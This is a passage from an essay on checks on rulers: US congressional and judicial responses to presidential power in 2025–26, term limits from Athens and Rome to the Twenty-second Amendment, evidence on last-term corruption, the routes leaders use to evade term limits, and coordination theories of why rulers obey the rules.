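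Studying one country over time removes some of these problems, since its geography and colonial history stay the same. But countries usually rewrite their constitutions during a crisis, a change of regime or the rise of a popular leader, any of which could change corruption by itself. Also, if checks work only when rivals control them, an average across all countries will combine places where checks matter a great deal with places where they hardly matter.

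Because so many prosperous countries place strong limits on their rulers, the comparisons are good evidence that such limits don't generally ruin a country. They are much weaker evidence that adding a particular check to a particular constitution will reduce abuse.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second term helps show whether members of Congress mainly defend their branch or their party. Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026. If party loyalty is stronger, Republican members should have accepted it when the president took over powers that belonged to Congress, instead of resisting to protect their branch.

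Control of spending is the clearest case. In July 2025 Congress agreed to Trump's request to cancel about $9 billion it had already approved, mostly for foreign aid, by 51 votes to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House. In late August Trump asked it to cancel another $4.9 billion. The law lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, but this money would expire in about a month, so it could lapse even if Congress never approved the cancellation. Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate's spending committee, said the move was illegal. Her chairmanship gave her the kind of personal stake that Madison had counted on, but the Republican majority did not act to stop the president.

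Republican senators came closer to resisting Trump over war. After US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, five of them joined the Democrats to advance a resolution requiring Congress's consent for further military action in Venezuela. He said publicly that the five should never hold office again. Within a week two of them had changed sides, and the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie to defeat the resolution.

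Republicans in Congress sometimes defied President Trump. In November 2025 the House voted 427 to 1 to make the justice department release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Trump had opposed the bill for months and stopped only when it was about to pass. Many Republican voters wanted the files, so members risked little with their own supporters by defying him. In February 2026 six House Republicans helped pass a resolution against his tariffs on Canada by 219 votes to 211, but overriding a veto would have required two-thirds of each chamber.

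Some Republicans may have gone along with Trump because they agreed with his policies, not out of loyalty to him. Agreement explains the spending dispute less well, because someone who wants to cut foreign aid can still object when a president does it without Congress's approval, and few Republicans did.

The Supreme Court was less predictable. Between May 2025 and February 2026 it decided several major disputes over presidential power:

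| Date | Case | What the Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | *Trump v. Wilcox* | The president could keep members of two independent agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissal |
| June 2025 | *Trump v. CASA* | Judges generally may not block a policy for people who are not part of the lawsuit |
| September 2025 | *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* | The administration could withhold $4 billion in foreign aid while the case continued |
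| December 2025 | *Trump v. Illinois* | The president could not deploy the National Guard in Illinois while the case continued |
| February 2026 | *Learning Resources v. Trump* | A 1977 emergency powers law does not let the president impose tariffs |

The September order meant the money could expire before anyone obtained a final judgment. Because Congress also did not act, its power to grant money had little force in that dispute. After *CASA*, opponents of a president who acts first may also need a class action or many separate lawsuits to stop a policy across the country.

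But the tariff ruling went against one of Trump's most important policies, and two of the three justices he appointed joined the 6–3 majority. Justices serve for life and never face a party primary, so a president has little power over them once they are seated. The ruling supports Madison's view that officials resist more readily when their jobs do not depend on the people they are meant to check. Even so, Trump announced new tariffs under another law the same day.

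Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, as the law firm WilmerHale reported that month in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, and they take control in January 2027. The president and the legal powers of Congress will stay the same, so the change should show fairly clearly how much Congress's checks on the president depend on party. Levinson and Pildes's account predicts many more investigations, subpoenas and refusals to fund the president's plans. The comparison will be imperfect because the voters who elected the new Congress may also be angrier with Trump than those who elected the old one.

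Trump's first term followed the pattern they describe. Republicans lost the House in the 2018 elections, and the Democratic majority impeached him in 2019 and again in 2021, but the Senate acquitted him both times. Seven Republicans voted to convict in the second trial, the most senators ever to vote against a president of their own party, but the total was ten votes short of the 67 required. The new Congress will also need Republican votes to remove him or override his vetoes. Voters can no longer threaten to deny him another term, because the Constitution bars him from being elected to one.

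## Rotation in office and term limits

The constitutional bar on electing Trump again applies whether or not anyone proves he abused his office, whereas impeachment requires an accusation and a trial. A term limit ends a ruler's authority on a fixed date, even if the ruler is honest, and anyone who wants that authority to continue has to change the rule or break it.

A term limit also sets a fixed date, so a breach is hard to dispute, whereas lawyers can argue for months about whether a president has exceeded an emergency power. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins argue in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* that this clarity probably makes limits easier to enforce, and that no other device is a perfect substitute.

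Livy recounts in *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation) that in the 430s BC the dictator Mamercus Aemilius proposed cutting the term of Rome's censors from five years to eighteen months. Censors registered citizens and assessed their property. Mamercus argued that when Romans could not limit an office's powers, they should limit how long anyone held it. The people approved the law, and he resigned his own office at once. The censors took revenge by raising his tax assessment eightfold and taking away his vote. Leading patricians disliked the law, but the revenge shocked them, because each expected to spend much longer living under censors than serving as one. Livy wrote four centuries later, and some historians think he misunderstood the law's purpose.

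### Athens and Rome

The *Constitution of the Athenians*, traditionally attributed to Aristotle, describes the rules in force in the 320s BC. Athenians filled most offices by lot, usually for a year. No one could hold the same civilian office twice, except for a seat on the Council of Five Hundred, which a citizen could hold for two years. The citizen who presided over the Council kept the public seal and the keys to the treasuries for a night and a day, and could not preside again.

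Choosing officials by lot made office hard to win through money or fame. Local districts had once sold the posts allotted to them, but the city took most of those posts away. The ban on repeating an office stopped anyone from building a following in it. Before taking office, a man had to show that he treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had served on campaign, and any citizen could accuse him. When he left, auditors examined his accounts. If a jury found that he had embezzled money or taken bribes, he had to repay ten times the amount.

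Athenians exempted their generals from rotation because inexperience could lose a war. They elected generals and could re-elect them without limit, and Pericles reportedly won fifteen years in a row. In place of rotation, the assembly voted about ten times a year on whether the generals were doing their duty, and a general who lost that vote stood trial.

Either of Rome's two annual consuls could obstruct the other. Later laws required ten years between consulships, set minimum ages for office, and required gaps between different offices. These intervals kept a popular man from moving straight from one command to the next, and made him a private citizen for a time, when others could prosecute him. Voters set the rules aside when they were frightened, as when they elected Marius consul five years running during a Germanic invasion. The Senate also extended the commands of generals fighting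 distant wars, so a commander could keep an army long after his year as consul.

In an emergency, a consul could appoint a dictator, who outranked every other magistrate but had a specific task, such as fighting an invader or holding an election. He was supposed to resign when he finished it. Ancient writers give six months as the maximum, though some historians doubt that this was a fixed rule. The Romans used the office at least 85 times over three centuries, according to the publisher's summary of Wilson's *Dictator*, and most dictators left as soon as they could.

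The Roman dictatorship lapsed after 202 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC with an army behind him and the task of rewriting the laws, which had no obvious end. He resigned after about two years. Caesar held the dictatorship for eleven days in 49 BC, then for a year, then received it for ten years, and early in 44 BC for life. A group of senators murdered him within weeks. With no end date to wait for, his opponents had lost their main reason to tolerate so much power in one man.

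### Jefferson, the Anti-Federalists and Hamilton

Americans had much experience with rotation before 1787. The Articles of Confederation, the first national constitution, limited delegates to Congress to three years in any six. In 1777, seven of the ten new state constitutions limited the executive's terms, according to the encyclopedia entry *Term Limits*. Many delegates at the Philadelphia convention wanted the president to serve a single seven-year term, and others wanted to allow a return after an interval, as Luther Martin of Maryland reported in an essay reprinted as *Antifederalist No. 71*, but the convention adopted neither rule.

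Thomas Jefferson objected in a letter, *To James Madison* (1787), that a president "will always be re-elected if the Constitution permits it" and so would hold office for life. He expected that foreign powers would then spend money and even send troops to get a friend into the post. He also predicted that a president who narrowly lost would allege false votes and refuse to leave. To prevent this, he proposed forbidding a second term.

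Jefferson's prediction about re-election was wrong. Voters replaced John Adams with him in 1800 and have voted out many presidents since. His fear about a defeated president was more perceptive. Trump alleged fraud after losing in 2020, and his supporters broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the result, though he left office when his term ended. A one-term rule would have kept him off the 2020 ballot.

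*Brutus, no. 16* (1788), an Anti-Federalist essay against the proposed Constitution, argued that senators would rarely lose their seats for mere incompetence. They would grant favours to many powerful friends, who would help them stay, and failing to re-elect a senator would come to look like an insult, so it would usually take gross misconduct to end a career. George Mason, another Anti-Federalist, told Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788 that rulers who know they will return to private life have the strongest reason to care about the people, because they will have to share the people's burdens.

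The pseudonymous *Federal Farmer, no. 11* (1788) makes a careful case for rotation in Congress. It considers rotation unnecessary in large state legislatures with frequent elections, since members changed anyway. But it argues that Congress would be small, distant and elected for longer terms, and that even good members would gradually lose sight of the people. It proposes that members sit out two years after serving four. It exempts judges and heads of departments, because their work took years to learn and they had superiors who could dismiss them.

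Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist 72* that barring a president from re-election would deprive the country of his experience just when he had acquired it, perhaps in the middle of a war. Each new president would also want to undo the last one's work. And half a dozen former presidents might wander among the people "like discontented ghosts", longing for a place they could never regain.

Hamilton's best argument against term limits shares his opponents' distrust of rulers. He feared that a president who could not be re-elected would have nothing to gain by behaving well. A greedy president who can hope for another term may restrain himself to keep the salary and honours of office, so that "his avarice might be a guard upon his avarice". If he has to leave regardless, he will take what he can before he goes. An ambitious president who has to leave may try to seize power instead. Hamilton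 added that a popular president might persuade the people to resent a rule that stopped them from choosing him. Jefferson also expected presidents to abuse power, but he worried about what they would do to stay in office.

### From Washington's example to the Twenty-second Amendment

George Washington retired in 1797 after two terms, although he could probably have stayed for life. He had told Lafayette in 1788 that he did not think compulsory rotation necessary, and his retirement was not obviously an argument for it. According to *What Washington Thought of a Third Term*, a draft of his farewell address included a passage on rotation, but the final text did not. Jefferson turned the retirement into a principle by citing it when he too decided to leave after two terms.

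The custom lasted more than 140 years, though *Can a US president run for a third term?* (Osborne, 2026) describes two serious attempts to break it. Ulysses Grant sought the Republican nomination in 1880 and lost on the 36th ballot. Theodore Roosevelt ran as a third-party candidate in 1912, after four years out of office, and also lost. But nobody could enforce the custom against a candidate whom voters wanted. Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940, with much of Europe under German occupation, and a fourth in 1944.

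Roosevelt's victory in 1940 fits Hamilton's argument that voters should be able to keep an experienced leader in an emergency. His victory in 1944 better supports Hamilton's opponents. Roosevelt was seriously ill, his doctors and advisers hid how ill he was, and he died less than three months into the term. Jefferson had warned in 1805 that popular affection might keep a president in office after he became "a dotard".

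Congress proposed the Twenty-second Amendment in 1947, with every voting Republican in favour and most Democrats against, and the states ratified it in 1951. It bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, or more than once after serving over two years of someone else's term. Republicans had lost the previous four presidential elections to Franklin Roosevelt, so party interest surely contributed. But the rule has bound both parties since, and the first president it barred from being elected again was Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican.

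### What officials do in their last term

Hamilton's prediction is hard to test on presidents because there are so few of them, but Brazil has thousands of mayors. A constitutional amendment in 1997 let them serve two consecutive terms, and in 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to trace how each had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the audit reports on 476 municipalities to compare mayors who could run again with mayors who could not.

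Auditors linked 5.5% of the money they examined to corruption under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors, and Ferraz and Finan estimate that the share was 27% lower under first-term mayors. A lottery chose which towns to audit, but it didn't determine which mayors were in their last term, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. The gap remained when the researchers compared towns where the previous mayor had narrowly won or lost re-election, although those estimates were less precise. It also remained when they compared first- and second-term mayors with similar political experience, which counts against the idea that second-term mayors steal more simply because they have learned how.

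The explanation combines selection with incentives. Suppose half of all candidates are honest, and dishonest mayors behave well in half of their first terms because they want a second. A quarter of first terms then involve theft. If voters dismiss the thieves and re-elect everyone else, two-thirds of second-term mayors will be honest, but the other third will all steal because a two-term limit bars them from running again. Second-term mayors are therefore more likely than first-term mayors to be honest, but also more likely to steal. If mayors could serve only once, half of all terms would involve theft, compared with about 29% under the two-term limit.

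Abolishing term limits would keep re-election possible in every term, but that prospect restrains only officials who might lose. Ferraz and Finan found a larger effect where elections were competitive, and Brazilian mayors faced a real risk of losing, since only about 40% had won re-election. A president who has spent fifteen years appointing judges and election officials and rewarding friendly broadcasters may have as little to fear from voters as one in a last term, but with no fixed date for leaving office. Even in the United States, more than 90% of House members who seek re-election usually win, though this is partly because weak members retire before they can lose.

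Officials in a last term also behave better when someone other than voters can punish them. In Brazilian municipalities with local media or a public prosecutor, Ferraz and Finan found little difference between first and second terms. The Athenians, who gave most officials only one term, seem to have understood this, since they audited every official on leaving office. But a ruler who expects a trial after leaving office has a strong reason to stay. According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, some people thought Caesar started the civil war because his enemies planned to prosecute him once he gave up his command.

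### Choosing a limit

Jefferson first wanted presidents to serve a single seven-year term, but in an 1805 letter excerpted in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson* he wrote that seven years was too long to be stuck with a president who was doing wrong. Eight years, with a chance to remove the president after four, came closer to what he wanted.

| Design | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
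| One term for life | Mexico's president, six years | Nobody can use the presidency to win re-election to it | Voters can never reward or dismiss a president |
| Two terms for life | The US president, four years each | Voters can dismiss a bad president halfway | The second term has no election to restrain it |
| No consecutive re-election | Chile's president, four years | The country can recall an experienced leader | A president can help an ally win and then return |

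Hamilton thought temporary exclusion from office would work almost like permanent exclusion because returning would be so uncertain. Evidence from Brazil supports him. Mayors there can run again after sitting out one term, but only 12% of those in their second term between 2001 and 2004 won in 2008. National leaders may find it easier to return. Michelle Bachelet and Sebastián Piñera alternated as president of Chile from 2006 to 2022, each leaving on time and returning once.

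A two-term limit is a reasonable compromise for a constitutional designer who mainly fears the worst rulers. It gives voters one chance to remove a sitting president, and after eight or ten years it stops the president from accumulating more favours and appointments. A single term is safer where incumbents can easily rig elections, because the vote on a second term would not restrain them.

### Who gains when officials have to leave

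Rotation shifts some power to people who stay, such as party leaders. From 1934 to 2000, every Mexican president left after one six-year term, and all belonged to the same party. The outgoing president usually picked the party's next candidate. Members of Congress could not seek immediate re-election either, so they depended on party leaders for their next job and had little reason to please the voters who had elected them.

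Several US states limited the terms of their legislators in the 1990s. Political scientists who surveyed state legislators found that governors and executive agencies gained influence, because new members knew less about budgets and programmes than the officials they were supposed to oversee. The evidence on lobbyists is more mixed. Inexperienced legislators may rely on lobbyists for information, but lobbyists also have to replace the relationships they lose when legislators leave.

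Federal Farmer had exempted heads of departments from rotation partly because their superiors could dismiss them. That safeguard weakens when the superior leaves every few years and the subordinate remains. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972, under eight presidents, and collected damaging information about politicians who might have removed him. In 1976 Congress limited later directors to a single ten-year term. Such limits apply only to public offices, so they don't cover party leaders and lobbyists, who can be just as permanent.

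## How leaders stay past their term limits

Presidents who want to outstay a term limit now rarely break it openly. They change the constitution, or use a court, a successor or another office to keep power while appearing to obey the limit. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins counted nine leaders between 1870 and 1993 who simply ignored a limit. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), by Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, found no such cases from 2000 onward.

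One study examined 234 cases, in 106 countries, in which an incumbent reached the end of their last permitted term. It reports that about a third of these incumbents tried to stay in office, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded. The one-third figure looks high, because the study lists only 60 attempts, or 26% of the cases, and Dixon and Landau, in *Constitutional End Games* (2020), derive a rate of roughly 25% from the same data. Forty of the 60 attempts succeeded.

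| Route | Attempts using it as the main route | Attempts using it as a second route | Successes as main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 0 | 25 |
| Writing a new constitution that restarts the count | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting a court to remove or reinterpret the limit | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Installing a controllable successor | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Versteeg and colleagues say that 66% of attempts to stay past term limits involved constitutional amendment and 44% involved other routes. Nine attempts combined two routes, and all nine succeeded. The shares add up to 110%, presumably because these nine count toward both.

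### The routes

Amending the constitution gives a president the strongest legal basis for staying, because the constitution then permits the extra years. In Rwanda in 2015, 3.6 million of about six million voters signed petitions asking parliament to let Paul Kagame run again. Both chambers approved the amendment by the required three-quarters majority, and more than 98% of voters approved it in a referendum. It limited future presidents to two five-year terms, but let Kagame run for another seven-year term first and then for those two, so he could stay until 2034. The referendum result is weak evidence of what Rwandans wanted, since few of them could safely campaign against him.

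All 16 presidents who tried to abolish their term limits succeeded, while 11 of the 15 who asked for one more term failed. This probably reflects how strong the presidents were, rather than abolition being easier than relaxing a limit. A president who controls the legislature can seek abolition, whereas a weaker one asks for a single extra term and may still be refused.

A new constitution can restart the count of a president's terms even if it contains a term limit. Evo Morales won Bolivia's presidency in 2005. A new constitution in 2009 allowed two consecutive terms, and he won again that December. In 2013 the constitutional court ruled that his first term did not count because it began under the old constitution, so he could run in 2014, although he had reportedly promised not to. Versteeg and colleagues doubt that presidents often write a constitution just to stay in office, because a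 constitutional assembly is hard to control. Robert Mugabe, for example, called for a new constitution in Zimbabwe and ended up with the country's first presidential term limits.

In 2016 Morales tried another way around the limit by asking voters to amend it, but they narrowly refused. The following year the constitutional court struck down the limit, reasoning that it violated politicians' right to stand for office. Courts in Nicaragua and Honduras had already removed limits in similar ways. Morales ran in 2019 and claimed victory, but his opponents alleged fraud. After weeks of protest, he resigned when the head of the army urged him to go.

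A president can also leave office and keep control through a successor. In 2008 Russia's constitution barred Vladimir Putin from a third consecutive term, so he became prime minister while his ally Dmitry Medvedev served as president. Putin returned to the presidency in 2012. This is the least reliable of the five routes because the successor gains the powers of the office and may use them against the former president.

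A leader needs only a plausible excuse to delay an election. Joseph Kabila's last permitted term in the Democratic Republic of Congo ended in December 2016, but officials said they could not register voters in time, and the constitutional court let him stay until a successor took over. In the meantime he made an opposition politician prime minister, though Dixon and Landau doubt that he was genuinely trying to share power. The election took place two years late.

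Faure Gnassingbé of Togo stayed in charge by moving power to a new office with no term limit, rather than by extending his term as president. He had been president since his father's death in 2005. In 2024 the legislature adopted a constitution that replaced the presidential system with a parliamentary one, and the next year he became president of the Council of Ministers. This post has sweeping executive authority, and the public does not elect its holder.

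### Who stops them

Fifteen of the 40 amendment attempts failed, a rate that Versteeg and colleagues round to 40%. They attribute 12 of these failures to popular resistance. Four of the 12 presidents gave up quickly when they saw they lacked support, while the other eight pressed on and provoked serious unrest.

In Paraguay, whose constitution allows one five-year term, President Horacio Cartes had majorities in both chambers and the backing of some of his opponents. The Senate passed his amendment to let him run again in 2017. Thousands then protested, some set fire to part of the Congress building, and the Catholic Church opposed the change. Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not run, and the lower chamber rejected the amendment. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned the parliament building and the army made President Blaise Compaoré resign after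 27 years in power.

Resistance to extending a president's rule can be peaceful. In 2002 Malawi's president, Bakili Muluzi, came within three votes of abolishing the term limit, having bribed some politicians and set his party's youth militia on others. He then asked for just one extra term, but that proposal came less close to passing. By then churches, students and foreign donors had organised against him, and some businessmen had joined them because they hoped a new president would give them more government contracts.

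In Zambia and Nigeria, presidents failed to stay past their term limits because their own parties turned against them. Ambitious colleagues have a reason to enforce a limit, since they cannot become president until the incumbent leaves.

President Álvaro Uribe of Colombia had already amended the constitution to win a second term when, in 2010, the constitutional court blocked a referendum on a third. Some reports put his approval at 90% at the time. The court found procedural faults and also held, by five votes to four, that the change would replace the constitution rather than amend it. Uribe left office when his second term ended. Dixon and Landau point out that he had not packed the court, and that rivals within his own coalition welcomed the ruling because it gave them a chance at the presidency.

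Niger's court tried to do the same in 2009. President Mamadou Tandja dismissed the judges, ruled by decree without the parliamentary approval he needed, and won his referendum. Soldiers overthrew him six months later. Versteeg and colleagues count Tandja among the presidents who did not ignore the constitution outright, so that category is broad enough to include a president who dismissed judges and ruled by decree without the required approval.

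Courts more often helped the president and played some part in 30% of the successful attempts. Some courts had little choice. In 2015 Burundi's constitutional court let Pierre Nkurunziza run for a third term. The court's vice-president fled to Rwanda and said that several judges had changed their votes after death threats.

Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents should rely on broad movements rather than courts. Their evidence supports this for countries where a president has already decided to try to stay. It is weaker evidence about courts in general, because a president who expects independent judges to refuse may never try, and the study cannot count those cases. A more recent case is also evidence in favour of courts. In 2024 President Macky Sall of Senegal, near the end of his second term, tried to postpone the election for his successor. The Constitutional Council blocked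 the delay amid strong public opposition, and Senegal voted that March.

### Leaders in office in 2026

*Overstaying Their Welcome*, a 2026 report by Grothe and Vaughan for the monitoring group Freedom House, counts at least 36 countries whose current leaders have altered term limits or benefited from such changes. One of these leaders is Yoweri Museveni of Uganda, who blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power" when he took power in 1986. Uganda's parliament removed the term limit in 2005 and the age limit in 2017, and he won another term in January 2026.

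In Chad, the government of Mahamat Idriss Déby abolished term limits in October 2025 and lengthened the term from five years to seven. Military leaders had installed him in 2021 after the death of his father, who had also removed a term limit to stay in power.

In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's allies in the legislature replaced the constitutional judges in 2021, and the new judges let him run for a second consecutive term, which he won in 2024. In July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term from five years to six.

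According to Grothe and Vaughan, more than 85% of the presidents seeking to prolong their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, and the rest govern Partly Free ones. They suggest that democratic institutions tend to prevent evasion, which is probably true, but the figure exaggerates the effect because evasion can also lower a country's rating. Nicaragua was Partly Free in 2009, when its supreme court let Daniel Ortega run again, and Not Free ten years later. The figure also covers only leaders still in power, so it omits democracies that defeated an attempt. Ratings from the year before each attempt would be better evidence.

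### Letting presidents come back

Dixon and Landau think that lifetime bans on re-election cause some of the evasion they are meant to prevent. Under such a ban, a president who leaves on time loses power for good and may also lose protection from prosecution. They would ban only consecutive terms, so that a president who leaves on time could return later and would have a reason to protect their reputation.

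A rough calculation shows how much a temporary ban might help, compared with a lifetime ban. Suppose that another term is worth 10 to a president and that two in three attempts to stay succeed. An attempt is then worth about 6.7, minus a third of the penalty for failure. Under a lifetime ban, leaving on time is worth nothing, so the penalty would have to be 20 to make an attempt pointless. Under a temporary ban, a president who leaves can run again later. Dixon and Landau cite a study of Latin America in which former presidents won about 40% of the time, compared with 83% to 90% for sitting presidents. If a term after a break is worth 8 today, a 40% chance of winning it makes leaving worth 3.2, and a penalty of about 10.4 is enough to deter an attempt. The temporary ban roughly halves the penalty needed, but a president who expects little punishment will still try.

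The break should also weaken the president, because other politicians can build support and voters find out whether they can manage without the old leader. Dixon and Landau's best example is Rafael Correa of Ecuador. In 2015, facing large protests, he accepted that his amendment abolishing term limits would take effect only after the 2017 election, so he could not run in it. His chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, won, turned against him, and held a referendum in 2018 that restored the limit and blocked Correa's return.

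This example also shows a weakness in the proposal. Correa probably agreed to leave because he expected to come back, and Ecuador avoided his return because Moreno broke with him. Other presidents can learn from this that a successor may block their return. As successors become more independent, a promise of return is worth less, and presidents have less reason to leave on time.

Dixon and Landau say they do not test their theory, and some of their cases count against it. Panama made presidents sit out two terms, but President Ricardo Martinelli still tried to amend the constitution and then to appoint friendly judges. He gave up only when his party and the public resisted. Vladimir Putin left the presidency for one term, came back, and in 2020 secured amendments that could keep him in office until 2036. To prevent such shadow rule, Dixon and Landau would temporarily bar former presidents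 from other high offices and perhaps from leading their parties. They would also consider barring close relatives from running, though they admit that a ban on spouses would mostly harm women.

Latin American countries have tried temporary bans on re-election since the 1850s, with very different results. Argentina's constitution of 1853 made presidents sit out a term. Julio Roca and Hipólito Yrigoyen both left on time and later won again, and the rule survived until Juan Perón's supporters removed it in 1949. In Mexico, Porfirio Díaz took power in 1876 under the slogan of no re-election and accepted a ban on consecutive terms. He handed the presidency to an ally in 1880, took it back in 1884, had the ban removed, and stayed until a revolution drove him out in 1911. Argentina had rival politicians who could hold power during the break, whereas Díaz's ally held the presidency until he could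 return.

Mexico's later experience favours a lifetime ban on re-election. In the 1920s its leaders relaxed the ban so that Álvaro Obregón could return as president, and an assassin killed him after he won the 1928 election. Mexico restored the lifetime ban in 1933, and no president has evaded it since. The ban may not be the only reason, because for most of that time other leaders of the ruling party wanted their own turn as president.

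### Making the limit harder to change

Many constitutions make term limits harder to amend. Dixon and Landau cite a count of 15 successful amendments in Africa, five of which went through parliament much like ordinary laws, so a higher threshold can matter. Burundi required 80% of the legislature to approve an amendment, and Nkurunziza went to the court after his failed by one vote.

Honduras protected its presidential term limit more strictly than almost any other country. Its 1982 constitution allowed one four-year term, made that rule unamendable, and imposed a ten-year ban from public office on anyone who proposed changing it. In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya, whom his opponents suspected of planning to change the rule through a referendum. In 2015 the supreme court ended the limit without an amendment by declaring it unconstitutional, and President Juan Orlando Hernández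 later ran again and won.

Requiring two separate votes helps only if different people control them. Nigeria's Senate stopped President Olusegun Obasanjo's third term in 2006, but both of Rwanda's chambers approved Kagame's amendment. El Salvador required two successive legislatures to approve any amendment, with an election in between so that voters could intervene. Bukele's party won that election and used the procedure once, to abolish the second vote. Six months later, it removed the term limit in a single day.

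Referendums on relaxing term limits have also had mixed results. Voters refused to relax the limit in Panama in 1998 and in Bolivia in 2016. Hugo Chávez lost a referendum in Venezuela in 2007 and won another in 2009. In Tajikistan, which had no free press or real opposition, the official result in 2016 was 95% in favour of letting the president stay.

South Korea's constitution has a more promising rule. It allows changes to the president's term, but they cannot benefit the president in office when they are proposed. This removes the main motive for evading term limits while still allowing the country to change them. The rule would not stop a president who controls the court that interprets it.

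### What a number adds

China's government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech but has never amended that guarantee. But when Xi Jinping wanted to stay president beyond ten years, the legislature amended the constitution, with 2,958 of 2,964 members in favour, although his more powerful post as party leader had no term limit. Even a government that faced almost no opposition preferred to change the limit rather than exceed it, because exceeding a numerical limit is so hard to deny.

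To get past a term limit, a president needs the help of legislators, judges, voters or a successor, any of whom may have reasons to refuse. Where the president controls all of them, as Kagame did, the limit is little more than a formality. It can even do damage, because a president may wreck other safeguards to get around it. In 2018 Burundians voted on a single package that lengthened presidential terms and removed some of the power-sharing guarantees that had helped end a civil war.

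About four in five leaders still left on time in Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins's longer historical survey. Of the 352 who had the chance to overstay, 89 tried and 71 succeeded. Some of those who left would have gone without a rule, as Washington did. The limit matters most for leaders who wanted to stay but doubted that enough people would help them, and no survey can show how many there were.

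## What makes a ruler obey the rules

A ruler who commands the army can order it to ignore a court, a legislature or the end of a term. Appointing a guardian to stop the ruler doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to control the guardian. Most explanations of why rulers obey the rules start from their need for help. One person cannot collect taxes, run prisons or occupy a parliament building alone, so the people who do these things can restrain a ruler by refusing.

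### Why the many obey

Étienne de La Boétie, a French lawyer, wondered why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has only two eyes, two hands and whatever power they give him. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote around 1550 and did not publish, he argues that if they stopped supporting the tyrant, he would fall like a statue that has lost its base, and they would not need to attack him.

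La Boétie thinks people obey a tyrant partly out of habit and partly for profit. The first generation submits to force, but their children have never known anything else and obey willingly. Five or six people close to the tyrant share in his plunder, six hundred profit under them, and those six hundred give posts in the provinces or the treasury to six thousand more.

Nearly two centuries later, Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers have nothing but opinion to support them, since the governed always have more force. A Roman emperor could drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume uses "opinion" to mean the beliefs that the government is useful, that the ruler has a right to power, and that people have a right to their property. He considers fear and the hope of reward secondary. Nobody expects favours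 from a man without authority, and one man's strength can hurt very few people, so we fear a tyrant because of what we think others will do for him.

If only one person follows La Boétie's advice to stop obeying a tyrant, the people who still obey will probably arrest that person. A tyrant whom everyone hates can therefore survive as long as each subject expects the others to keep obeying.

Opinion also affects which abuses a ruler can get away with. In another essay, Hume observes that the Ottoman sultan could take any individual's life or fortune but could not impose new taxes, while a French king could tax as he pleased but would have endangered himself by attacking individuals' lives and fortunes.

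### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. A ruler faces two groups of citizens and can exploit one, both or neither. Resistance succeeds only if both groups resist.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, give a numerical version of his game. A group loses 6 when the ruler exploits it, but the ruler gains only 3 because half of what the ruler takes is lost. A ruler who exploits one group passes 1 of the 3 to the other group to buy its support. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance works. Each cell below lists the results for the ruler, group A and group B. The case where the ruler exploits only B is the second row with A and B swapped.

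| Ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit neither | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Exploit A, share with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Exploit both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the ruler exploits both groups, each does best by doing what the other does. A group gets a payoff of 2 if it gives in, 7 if both groups resist, and 1 if it resists alone, so it should resist whenever it thinks the other group has more than a one in six chance of joining it.

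A clever ruler therefore exploits only one group. If that group is A, B gets 9 by giving in and at most 8 by resisting, so B never helps in a single round. A knows this and gives in too.

If the game continues indefinitely, the same payoffs can lead to two different outcomes. In the good one, each group resists any exploitation of either, as long as the other has always done so. If B ever takes the bribe, the groups stop defending each other and the ruler exploits both from then on. B therefore compares 7 now and 8 in every later round with 9 now and 2 in every later round. If B gives each round half the weight of the one before, resisting is worth 15 and the bribe 11. Resisting is better whenever that fraction is more than a quarter. The ruler would get 0 from exploitation and gets 6 without it, so the ruler leaves both groups alone.

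In the bad outcome, A never resists because it expects B to take the bribe every time, and B has no reason to resist alone. Each round, the ruler collects 8, B gets 9 and A gets 2, and this continues indefinitely. The groups may be just as patient and care just as much about their rights as in the good outcome, with the only difference being what each expects the others to do.

To deter a ruler from exploiting them, two groups have to agree on what counts as exploitation. If group A sees an emergency decree as an abuse while group B sees it as a necessity, B will not resist and A will not expect it to. A constitution can settle this in advance by naming acts that both groups will treat as a signal to resist. These written limits can then restrain the ruler, because a visible breach makes each group think the other is more likely to resist.

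Weingast applies the theory to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Crown, with Tory support, attacked the Whigs' local power. James II then turned on the Tories too, and leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed royal acts that both parties now condemned, such as suspending laws or raising money without Parliament's consent.

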